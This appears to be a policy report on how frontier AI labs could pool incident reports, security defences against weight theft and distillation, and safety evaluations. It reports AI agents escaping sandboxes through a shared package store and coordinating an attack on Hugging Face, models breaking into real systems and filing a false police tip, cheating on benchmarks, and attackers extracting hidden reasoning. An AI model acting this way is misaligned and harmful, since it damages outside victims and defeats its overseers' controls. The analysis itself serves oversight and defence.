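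OpenAI confined the investigation mostly to 7–13 July and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, an internal prototype that OpenAI had shut down. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where the researchers also posted the report, objected to calling an investigation on such terms independent. In METR's defence, it noted in the report where OpenAI had removed anything important to METR's conclusions, and OpenAI twice invited the team back to fill gaps in the data. The scope may be a more serious limit. According to the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the team did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation. It therefore couldn't explain why staff had missed the earlier signals, which another lab's managers might most want to know.

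The details that emerged differ in how much they reveal about OpenAI's training recipe.

| Detail | What another lab could do with it | What it reveals about the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could communicate and reach the internet through a shared package store | Search its logs and close the same route | Almost nothing |
| Many agents that cheated had impossible tasks | Remove broken tasks from its tests | Very little |
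| The agents' reasoning before they joined the attack | Build monitors that recognise similar reasoning | Something; OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts, citing intellectual property |
| How OpenAI trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents | Judge whether its own training carries the same risk | A great deal; OpenAI described this only in outline |

OpenAI could therefore have given other labs the most urgent warning in May at almost no commercial cost.

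At least one competitor acted on the warning once it came. Two days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic began searching its own records, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In 141,006 evaluation runs, it found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach before publishing had not noticed the break-ins.

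These models had an open path to the internet, so the technical details of the Artifactory flaws wouldn't have helped Anthropic find the incidents. The useful part of OpenAI's warning was the more general lesson that a lab should check whether its supposedly sealed tests are sealed. Anthropic's account credits OpenAI's public disclosure and doesn't mention the Forum's private channel.

### Late discovery and late notice

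Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

OpenAI began publishing a series of incident reports in September, releasing the first six under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) notes that the company also introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally. Four more reports followed in October. OpenAI classed two of the new incidents as critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they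 happened, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June and the government didn't hear of it until September.

On 9 October Anthropic described a group of less serious events in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its tools. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, and so gave less detail about each case.

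On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and the model submitted one of the sensitive forms, sending Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police said the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip was unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

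Delays like these limit how useful shared reports can be. If a lab takes three months to notice an incident, its rivals get the warning three months late even if it tells them the same day. Sharing ways to detect incidents might therefore help more than speeding up the reports. Anthropic now runs a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a human, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Its staff also found misconfigured sandboxes that models had exploited without compromising anything outside. These were near misses, and other labs could check for the same mistakes.

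### Counting events that almost never happen

Pooling also helps labs estimate the frequency of rare events. Suppose a lab watches a model through *N* runs and sees no escape. If the chance of an escape is *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *N* ≈ 3 / *N*

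A lab with one million clean runs can conclude that the rate is below about 3 per million. If four labs pool a million clean runs each, the bound falls to 0.75 per million.

A larger pool is also more likely to catch a rare event. If the event occurs once per million runs on average, a lab with a million runs has a 63% chance of seeing at least one case, while a pool of four million runs has a 98% chance. The lab working alone therefore has a 37% chance of seeing no cases, and might conclude that the problem doesn't exist.

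The pooled bound applies only to the average across the four labs' models. If three models never escape and the fourth escapes three times per million runs, the average is 0.75 per million. For the fourth model, pooling gives no better guarantee than its own million runs, unless there is separate evidence that the models behave alike.

If monitors catch only a fraction *d* of escapes, the bound weakens further, to 3 / (*dN*). At 10% detection, four million runs with no detected escape give a bound of 7.5 per million, which is weaker than the 3 per million one lab could get from a million runs with perfect detection.

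Labs also count different things. Anthropic's July review found three incidents involving six runs, so the rate was 21 per million runs counting incidents, or 43 per million counting affected runs. When UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is nearly 5,000 times the higher of Anthropic's two rates, but UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and "unsanctioned actions" is a broader category than break-ins. Combining the two sets of runs would therefore give a rate that doesn't accurately describe either test.

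The formula's assumption that failures are independent can also be wrong. The 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face shared discoveries and assigned each other tasks, so counting them as 700 separate failures would be misleading.

Pooled counts would mean little unless each lab recorded the kind of model, the test conditions and its definition of an event. Each lab would also need to estimate what share of events its monitor catches, for instance by inserting known examples into the logs and counting how many the monitor finds. Labs could report most of this on a standard form without revealing how they trained their models.

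### Disclosing a weakness without the method

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies considered the discovery too dangerous to publish in full. They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

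Defenders can act on even this much, because the remedy doesn't depend on the method of attack. NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by mid-2027. Ordinary software flaws are harder to handle this way because whoever repairs them needs the details, as JFrog did to fix the Artifactory flaws.

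Most readers of such a statement have to take it on trust. After a US briefing, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026), but few organisations get such briefings. Vague warnings can also cause alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting messages that week unsettled financial markets.

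The disclosure also helps attackers, who will search for a weakness with more confidence once they know it exists. Withholding the algorithms' names makes that search longer. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that adversaries could make similar discoveries anyway, which is a reason to give defenders an early start.

Labs could handle some jailbreaks in a similar way. Whoever found the jailbreak would tell every lab which type of safeguard failed, and give the working prompts only to the engineers who have to fix it.

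### Why a lab might keep quiet

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's technical report is an obvious place to look for evidence that the attack was foreseeable. In it, OpenAI lists warning signs from May, June and early July, and concedes that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". A lawyer at another lab might reasonably conclude that the lab's own incident reports should disclose less.

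OpenAI might have faced a lawsuit anyway. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The temptation to keep quiet is greater when the victims haven't noticed, as with the incidents Anthropic found in July. The company still disclosed them, so fear of liability doesn't always keep labs quiet, although Anthropic's disclosure came nearly four months before California's suit.

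Even outside investigators feel this pressure. METR acknowledged that it didn't want to discourage labs from inviting researchers in after future incidents, and that this influenced its judgement in drafting and editing. But it stands by its conclusions.

Reputation works in a similar way. Labs that publish incidents get headlines about agents "going rogue", while a lab that never looks for incidents has nothing to publish. Reports can also become a way to compete. In its July post, Anthropic praised OpenAI for its disclosure and then listed several ways its own incidents differed, including that Anthropic had found them through a proactive review. The comparison was relevant, but it also made Anthropic look better than OpenAI.

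Labs can also free-ride on each other's reports, because the lab that writes one spends staff time and risks legal trouble and embarrassment, while its rivals get most of the benefit. The Forum could require every member to run the same search of its records and report the result, even when it finds nothing. This would be fairer than a quota of reports, which would reward labs for having more incidents or for padding the list with trivial ones. Clean results are useful too, as the calculation above shows.

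### Protecting those who report

The simplest remedy is for an intermediary, perhaps the Forum's own staff, to remove the lab's name before passing a report on. This would work for common near misses, such as a misconfigured sandbox. But with only six members, it wouldn't hide the source of a distinctive incident, and removing enough detail to do so might make the report useless. Recipients would also need a way to ask the anonymous lab questions through the intermediary.

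The Frontier Model Forum mentions aviation as an industry to learn from. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report unsafe events to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the reporters' identities before sharing the lessons. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty. The protection excludes crimes and accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately. US law keeps the board's own reports out of lawsuits for damages, although courts may admit its investigators' factual findings.

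Anonymity is easier to preserve among many thousands of pilots than among six companies, so NASA's system may be a better model for protecting a lab's employees than for protecting the lab. Under such a system, an engineer who saw agents exchanging notes in May could have reported it to an outside body without waiting for managers to see that it mattered. The engineer would need protection from both the employer and the government, and a rule about which confidential details the report could include.

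For the companies, lawmakers could bar plaintiffs from using a shared safety report as evidence while leaving them free to sue over the incident and obtain the underlying logs. Labs would then have less reason to write vague reports, but would still pay for the harm they caused. Full immunity would go too far, because it would reduce the incentive to prevent incidents. Lawmakers could also make the protection conditional on prompt notice to victims, which would address the delays of 2026. (Antitrust protection is a separate matter.)

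A reporting system can protect near misses and still treat serious incidents more strictly. METR wants labs to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If a lab could still choose the investigators' dates and questions, as OpenAI did, its rivals would learn only about the parts of the incident it was willing to have examined.

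## Can labs defend themselves together against theft and copying?

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped through Artifactory, a commercial program that many other companies also run. Frontier labs share many suppliers, so they can also use many of the same remedies. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House subcommittee in June that securing advanced AI mostly takes familiar methods (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He lists basic controls that would suit a bank equally well, such as access limits, continuous monitoring and hired testers who try to break in.

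### Security work that every lab has to do

| Work | What a lab does | What it can publish | What it should keep private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Keeps few copies, encrypts them, requires two people to approve access, limits how fast data can leave | The controls and how to build them | Where the copies are, who can approve access, the exact limits |
| Vetting staff and suppliers | Checks backgrounds, restricts access by job, inspects what it buys | Vetting standards and supplier questionnaires | Current investigations, suppliers' unrepaired flaws |
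| Hardening clusters | Isolates machines, removes unneeded programs, installs repairs | Recommended settings, flaws it has repaired | Network maps, flaws it has not repaired |
| Detecting intruders | Logs activity and looks for anything unusual | Kinds of activity worth logging | Alarm thresholds, clues to an attacker who is still active |

The limit on outgoing data shows why the two kinds of information need different treatment. A two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but 18 days at a hundredth of that speed. The limit gives staff time to notice a theft, and labs can share the method without revealing anything about their models. But if a lab published its exact alarm setting, a thief could copy the file just slowly enough to avoid triggering the alarm.

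Advice about AI agents is also easy to publish. Meserole recommends that, in higher-risk uses, no single agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. This restriction makes agents less useful.

### RAND's security levels

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which ranks a lab's security by the strongest attacker it could probably stop.

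| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

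RAND's researchers judged that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that getting there would take help from national security agencies.

Labs have since used the scale or something like it. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends higher RAND levels for models with more dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a stricter standard of its own, with two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. It was designed to stop criminals and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated attackers. The European Union's 2025 code of practice asks signatories to protect their models against insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is close to SL3.

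A pool could keep out firms with weak security by requiring a minimum level on such a scale. But a company's own description of its security is weak evidence, so the members would need an outside assessor they all trust.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. Meserole reports that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a common test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own.

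Some companies that build competing models took part. Anthropic named Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft among its launch partners. It did not list OpenAI or Meta, and OpenAI had launched its own programme for defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February.

Glasswing is closer to a supply arrangement than a pool, because Anthropic owned the model, Mythos, and chose who could use it. The partners could query Mythos but did not get its weights. Still, when a partner fixes a flaw in a widely used operating system or browser, every lab that runs that software becomes safer, even if it never used Mythos.

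Anthropic took a risk by letting rivals query its strongest model, since they could have trained on the answers. It could accept the risk partly because it knew who the partners were and could hold them to a contract, whereas distillers usually hide who they are.

### How a distillation campaign works

A lab can guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of their value through adversarial distillation, because this kind of copying requires only the model's answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) notes that distillation has many legitimate uses, such as making a small, cheap version of a company's own model.

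*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes four things a distiller can get from a stronger model: new training examples, its step-by-step reasoning, cleaned-up versions of existing data, and grades for another model's attempts at a task. Labs worry most about the reasoning, and most hide the full version from users. OpenAI found that models trained on another model's exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security than models trained on summaries, according to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026).

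Getting enough answers takes many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that Chinese labs buy access from resellers because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic bans an account, the reseller opens another.

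Individual requests usually look innocent. A student might well ask a model to analyse data and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such a request tens of thousands of times.

### What the labs disclosed in 2026

On 12 February OpenAI warned US lawmakers that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using "obfuscated methods" to get round OpenAI's defences, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). The same day, Google publicly described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, but did not say who was responsible.

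Anthropic named three Chinese labs on 23 February. It attributed about 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through a total of about 24,000 accounts. It identified the labs from network addresses and account data, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of a still larger campaign in June. By September Anthropic had described attacks from seven China-based labs, according to ThePrint.

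The value of this text is hard to judge. CNAS cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It compares this with the roughly 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and concludes that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". A third would be about 8 to 21 times as large. If the exchanges were all of similar length, DeepSeek's share was only 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than it used for R1, while MiniMax's share was far bigger.

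A distillation campaign can be spread thinly across thousands of users, as one against OpenAI was in July. OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, or about four each, so a limit on requests per account would have caught almost nothing. OpenAI had found 15,000 suspicious users by the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July.

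OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who copied encrypted reasoning into a new conversation and had the model write it out in plain text, without breaking the encryption. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity but published no evidence. It also found the same weakness in other companies' models and shared information about the incident with the Frontier Model Forum. Other labs can use a warning like that to fix the weakness without learning how OpenAI trains its models.

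### Which clues could labs exchange?

CNAS sorts the signs of distillation into four types.

| Type of clue | Examples | How distillers hide it | Risk in sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Repeated templates, requests for full reasoning | Rewording | Reveals what customers are working on |
| Identity | Payment card, email address, account age | Bought or stolen credentials | Identifies people, and tells rivals who a lab's customers are |
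| Network | Internet address, country of origin | Proxies and rented servers | Labs may block innocent users of the same servers |
| Behaviour | Volume, timing, a sudden switch to a new model | Mixing in ordinary traffic | Labs may mistake legitimate heavy users for distillers |

Someone distilling an OpenAI model can split their requests among OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's, so that no company sees them all. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it won't show their prompts to the companies whose models they use. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests on to many providers, can also hide the customer's identity. Labs may therefore need information from cloud companies and resellers even more than from one another. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already belong to the Forum, but the routing services do not.

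CNAS suggests that labs exchange hashes of prompts. A hash is a short code that software calculates from text, and identical texts always give the same code, so two labs can discover that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. Technology companies have used this method for years to find copies of terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism.

However, distillers reword their prompts, and changing a single word completely changes an ordinary hash. Labs would have to strip out the parts that vary before hashing, or use a method that gives similar codes to similar texts. Hashes can also reveal prompts, because anyone who can guess a short prompt can hash the guess and check for a match.

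An invented example shows what labs could gain by adding up their counts. Suppose three labs each receive an average of 400 innocent requests a day that match a certain template. If the requests arrive independently, the daily count typically varies by about √400, or 20. Each lab sets its alarm at 460, which is three times that variation above the average. A distiller then sends each lab 40 extra requests, so each counts 440, too few to set off its alarm.

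Together the labs would normally expect 1,200 requests, with a typical variation of √1,200, or about 35. The same rule puts the joint alarm at about 1,304, so the joint count of 1,320 triggers it. Adding the counts triples the distiller's signal but multiplies the random variation by only √3.

In real traffic, a popular new coding tool might send more innocent requests to all three labs on the same day. If the labs' counts always rose and fell together, the joint variation would be 60 and the alarm would have to be set at 1,380, which the campaign wouldn't reach. Labs would gain more from finding an exact match, such as the same payment card behind accounts at all three.

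### How far have the Forum's members gone?

In April, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that three labs were cooperating through the Forum to detect distillation. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026) described an effort to "spot and block" it. But Meserole told Congress in June that antitrust law had made the Forum's members "fairly conservative" about even discussing ways to spot distillation, and that they had not yet talked about countering it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes these remarks.

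Bloomberg and Meserole can both be right if Forum members exchanged clues and each then decided alone which accounts to block. Bloomberg described cooperation on detection, which Meserole did not deny. Labs may also have talked outside the Forum. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and authorities, but did not say through which channel.

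Meserole's account is the better evidence for what happened inside the Forum, since he runs it and spoke on the record. He had a reason to stress the obstacle, though, because his written testimony asks for clearer antitrust guidance. The Just Security article exaggerates when it claims that US companies "are not collaborating with each other" to stop distillation. It was written by people who had helped develop the proposed antitrust exemption.

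Information sharing continued after the hearing. OpenAI passed on its findings about the July campaign, and in November it said it was sharing indicators of attacks with the industry. A lab that repairs a flaw after such a warning is arguably also countering distillation, so the two activities overlap.

Joint countermeasures might include common checks on new customers, simultaneous bans, or an agreement to release new models only to trusted partners at first. The Just Security article makes a good argument for agreeing to restrict releases. If several labs have similar models, a distiller needs access to only one of them, so a lab that restricts its model alone loses sales and may protect little. But such an agreement would limit what competitors sell, so it is more like a pause than an exchange of warnings.

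### Has distillation narrowed the American lead?

Meserole testified that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut that lead to between 4 and 6 months. Just Security reports that UK AISI found a gap between closed and open-weight models in cybersecurity of 6 to 10 months in 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's figure for the same field was 6 to 7 months.

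Meserole and UK AISI give roughly similar recent figures but different estimates of the change. The midpoint of Meserole's range fell by ten months, and UK AISI's fell by two and a half months. They compared different groups of models, and Meserole's starting point may be much earlier than UK AISI's.

The cause is harder to establish than the size of the gap. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), foreign labs have used distillation extensively to keep pace, and the Chinese developer Zhipu copied the cyber capabilities of leading US models. A White House official said Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable while developing Kimi K3. Even if both accusations are true, they don't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without the copying.

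CNAS considers distillation a serious threat but concedes that nobody can isolate how much it contributes to Chinese models' performance. A proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, and could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding than in abstract puzzles. This may be because coding skills are easier to copy, or because Chinese labs have concentrated on coding, which customers pay for. Chinese developers also have skilled researchers and publish methods that other Chinese labs can use.

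### What each lab can do alone

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in July that labs can also address distillation with technology, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Some results since then support him. In October Anthropic reported early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by 90% to 99%, though that figure can't include distillers Anthropic has failed to notice. In November OpenAI reported that, in its own tests with six attacking models, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Real distillers will look for methods that the tests left out.

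OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an approach that combines changes to model training with safeguards, detection and enforcement. Labs can share clues for detection fairly freely, but sharing changes to training comes closer to revealing how they make their models. OpenAI still published general lessons for the rest of the industry.

These defences also have limits that better cooperation might not remove. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that a distiller can buy other people's past conversations with a model. Those people may have done nothing suspicious, so neither the lab that runs the model nor its rivals would have a reason to block them. If one lab's models become much harder to distill, distillers may move to another lab's.

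These defenses also burden ordinary customers. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but a customer may still have to pay for a blocked request. At an error rate of 0.1%, a service with 100 million requests a day would wrongly flag 100,000 of them. O’Shei objects to hiding a model's reasoning because customers use that reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong. The policy researcher Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

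### Whose interests would shared defence protect?

Labs defend themselves against distillation partly to protect their revenue. US officials have estimated that distillation costs American companies billions of dollars a year in lost profits, according to Business Today. Distillation is also a real safety concern, because a distilled model may have dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, and anyone can download it if its developer releases the weights. The same measures protect both revenue and safety, so outsiders can't easily tell which one motivates a lab.

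The companies' own conduct also makes it awkward for them to defend intellectual property. Fortune (2026) questioned where the line is between the conduct Anthropic complained of and standard industry practice, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. That doesn't excuse fraudulent accounts, but it is a reason to be careful about letting the largest labs decide together what counts as theft.

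A shared blacklist would be the most worrying version. Suppose a start-up pays for its accounts honestly but uses a model's answers to build a competing product, against the terms of service. One lab might reasonably cut it off. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did so based on one lab's report, the start-up would lose three of its main suppliers at once, and it has no seat at the Forum. Labs could reduce this danger by sharing only evidence of fraud or coordinated accounts, deciding separately how to respond, and giving customers a way to appeal.

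Sharing information about accounts could also compromise users' privacy. CNAS wants labs to exchange only "noncontent" signals and to leave out personal information about legitimate users. But resellers' accounts also carry ordinary people's requests, and labs often can't tell which users are legitimate until they have investigated. Anthropic used account data to trace some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and a lab could identify a journalist or a dissident in the same way. US law also restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. It has an exception for protecting a provider's own property, but how far that exception covers exchanges like these is unsettled. Labs could delete unmatched clues after a few days and share names and card numbers only if several of them had already found signs of the same campaign.

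## Can rivals build and run the same tests?

Most public data about the safety of AI models comes from the companies that make them, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). Each lab writes its own tests of whether a model would help someone build a weapon or break into a network, or would deceive its user. Several labs therefore pay for similar work, and outsiders struggle to compare the results.

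A good test can take months to build but cost little to run. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing hacking ability. When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra attacked the network in November, the median successful run cost $168 in model usage, so all twelve runs cost roughly $2,000. Another lab could use the finished network for very little money.

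### Six parts of a test

Labs don't have to share a whole test or nothing. They could pool some of its parts and keep the rest.

| Part | What sharing gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Labs measure the same thing | Questions leak into training data; some contain hazardous knowledge |
| Simulated environments | Labs save months of building | Every user inherits the same mistakes; agents may escape |
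| Software that runs tests | Labs use the same tools, prompts and limits | A bug distorts everybody's results |
| Graders | Labs apply one definition of failure | Labs train models to satisfy the grader; the grader misreads some models |
| Human baselines | Labs pay skilled people to attempt the tasks only once | The figures go out of date, and depend on the tools people had |
| Expert testers | Labs get scarce specialists who have seen many models | Experts have limited hours, and learn each lab's weak points |

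Human baselines are probably the easiest part to share, because they reveal nothing about anyone's model. They also give model scores a point of comparison. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering task that UK AISI estimated might take a human expert about 12 hours.

Software is nearly as easy. UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in 2024 and has kept adding to it. AISI now also gives away dozens of ready-made tests, a toolkit for building sandboxes, a library for experiments on controlling untrustworthy models, and tools for reading the long records of agent runs. A lab can adopt any of these without telling a competitor.

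Expert testers are harder to share because they can attack only one lab's model at a time. The security company Gray Swan gets around the shortage by running public competitions. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 19 of them since September 2024, with 147 models, 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes. Public competitions work for finding jailbreaks, which amateurs can do, but they wouldn't work for judging whether a model's advice on growing a virus is correct.

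### Leaked questions and looked-up answers

Leaked questions can inflate a model's score a great deal. Suppose a model can really solve a share *a* of the questions, and a share *c* of them have leaked into its training data. If it gets every leaked question right, its score is

*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

A model with a true ability of 40% scores 58% if 30% of the questions leaked. It would appear to beat a better model that scored 50% with no leaked questions. Anyone who knew *c* could correct the score, but a lab with trillions of words of training data often doesn't know it.

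Old tests also become too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder as well as less familiar, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

An agent with internet access doesn't even need to have memorised the answers. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 CyBench tasks, whose solutions are online. The models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of tasks without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. Some models searched the web for solutions, and others read the answer files on the test machine. NIST earlier found cheating in just 0.3% of CyBench logs. The two figures use different denominators and probably different models, but a hundredfold gap suggests that the auditors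 were also looking for different things.

The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret, as Gray Swan does. But a closed model runs on its owner's computers, so a tester has to send the questions there, where the owner could record them. The tester has to trust the lab's promise to delete them. Testers can run open-weight models on their own machines, so they don't have to share the questions with the lab.

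Sharing test questions among more labs means more leaks, but it would also leave each lab with less work to do when the questions need replacing. If four labs each wrote a quarter of a new test every few months, most of the questions would be new to each lab. Each lab would have to leave the questions it wrote out of its own score.

### Tests that are dangerous to hold or to run

A serious biology test has to cover the obstacles that stop an amateur from making a weapon, and its answer key explains how to get past them. Even the results can be sensitive. When the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, the British one withheld its biology findings, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. For such tests, labs could have one custodian hold the questions, run the models and return only scores.

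Records of cyber tests are hazardous too. In Zero Energy, the models devised new attack techniques, so a full transcript of a successful run may contain working instructions for an attack. Such a transcript is also good training data for the next model. Labs in a pool should therefore handle transcripts more cautiously than the test itself.

Running a cyber test can also harm people outside it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Tests run by governments carry the same risk. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the UK AISI incident with Claude Mythos 5 also involved OpenAI's models. By October the institute had tightened its security and said that more work remained. OpenAI plans to give outside testers a list of recommended security controls for higher-risk evaluations.

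One reason to share test environments, rather than have every lab build its own, is that a few well-guarded facilities are easier to secure than a dozen improvised ones. But a mistake at a shared facility would affect every lab that used it and might stop all their testing at once.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tried in 2025

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. OpenAI used a public programming interface to reach the Claude models, so this was black-box testing. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models that would have interrupted the tests. They published their findings on 27 August.

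OpenAI's tests fell into four families.

| Family | What OpenAI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model keeps to its built-in instructions when a user tries to override them | Both Claude models and o3 scored a perfect 1.000 at protecting a password; Claude did best when users contradicted the built-in instructions |
| Jailbreaks | In the main test, 60 forbidden requests, each in about 20 disguises | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly above Claude; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse |
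| Hallucination | Whether a model invents facts | Claude refused to answer as much as 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less and invented more |
| Scheming | Whether a model deceives people or works against them | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning switched on |

Anthropic tested how models handled requests for harmful help, and tested them for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily), sabotage and self-preservation. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of its results, reported that no model was egregiously misaligned and that o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse than comparable Claude models did. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that some of these three OpenAI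 models' answers included detailed instructions for making drugs.

So each company published results in which a competitor's model beat one of its own. That makes the results more believable than a lab's usual claim that its new model is better than its last one.

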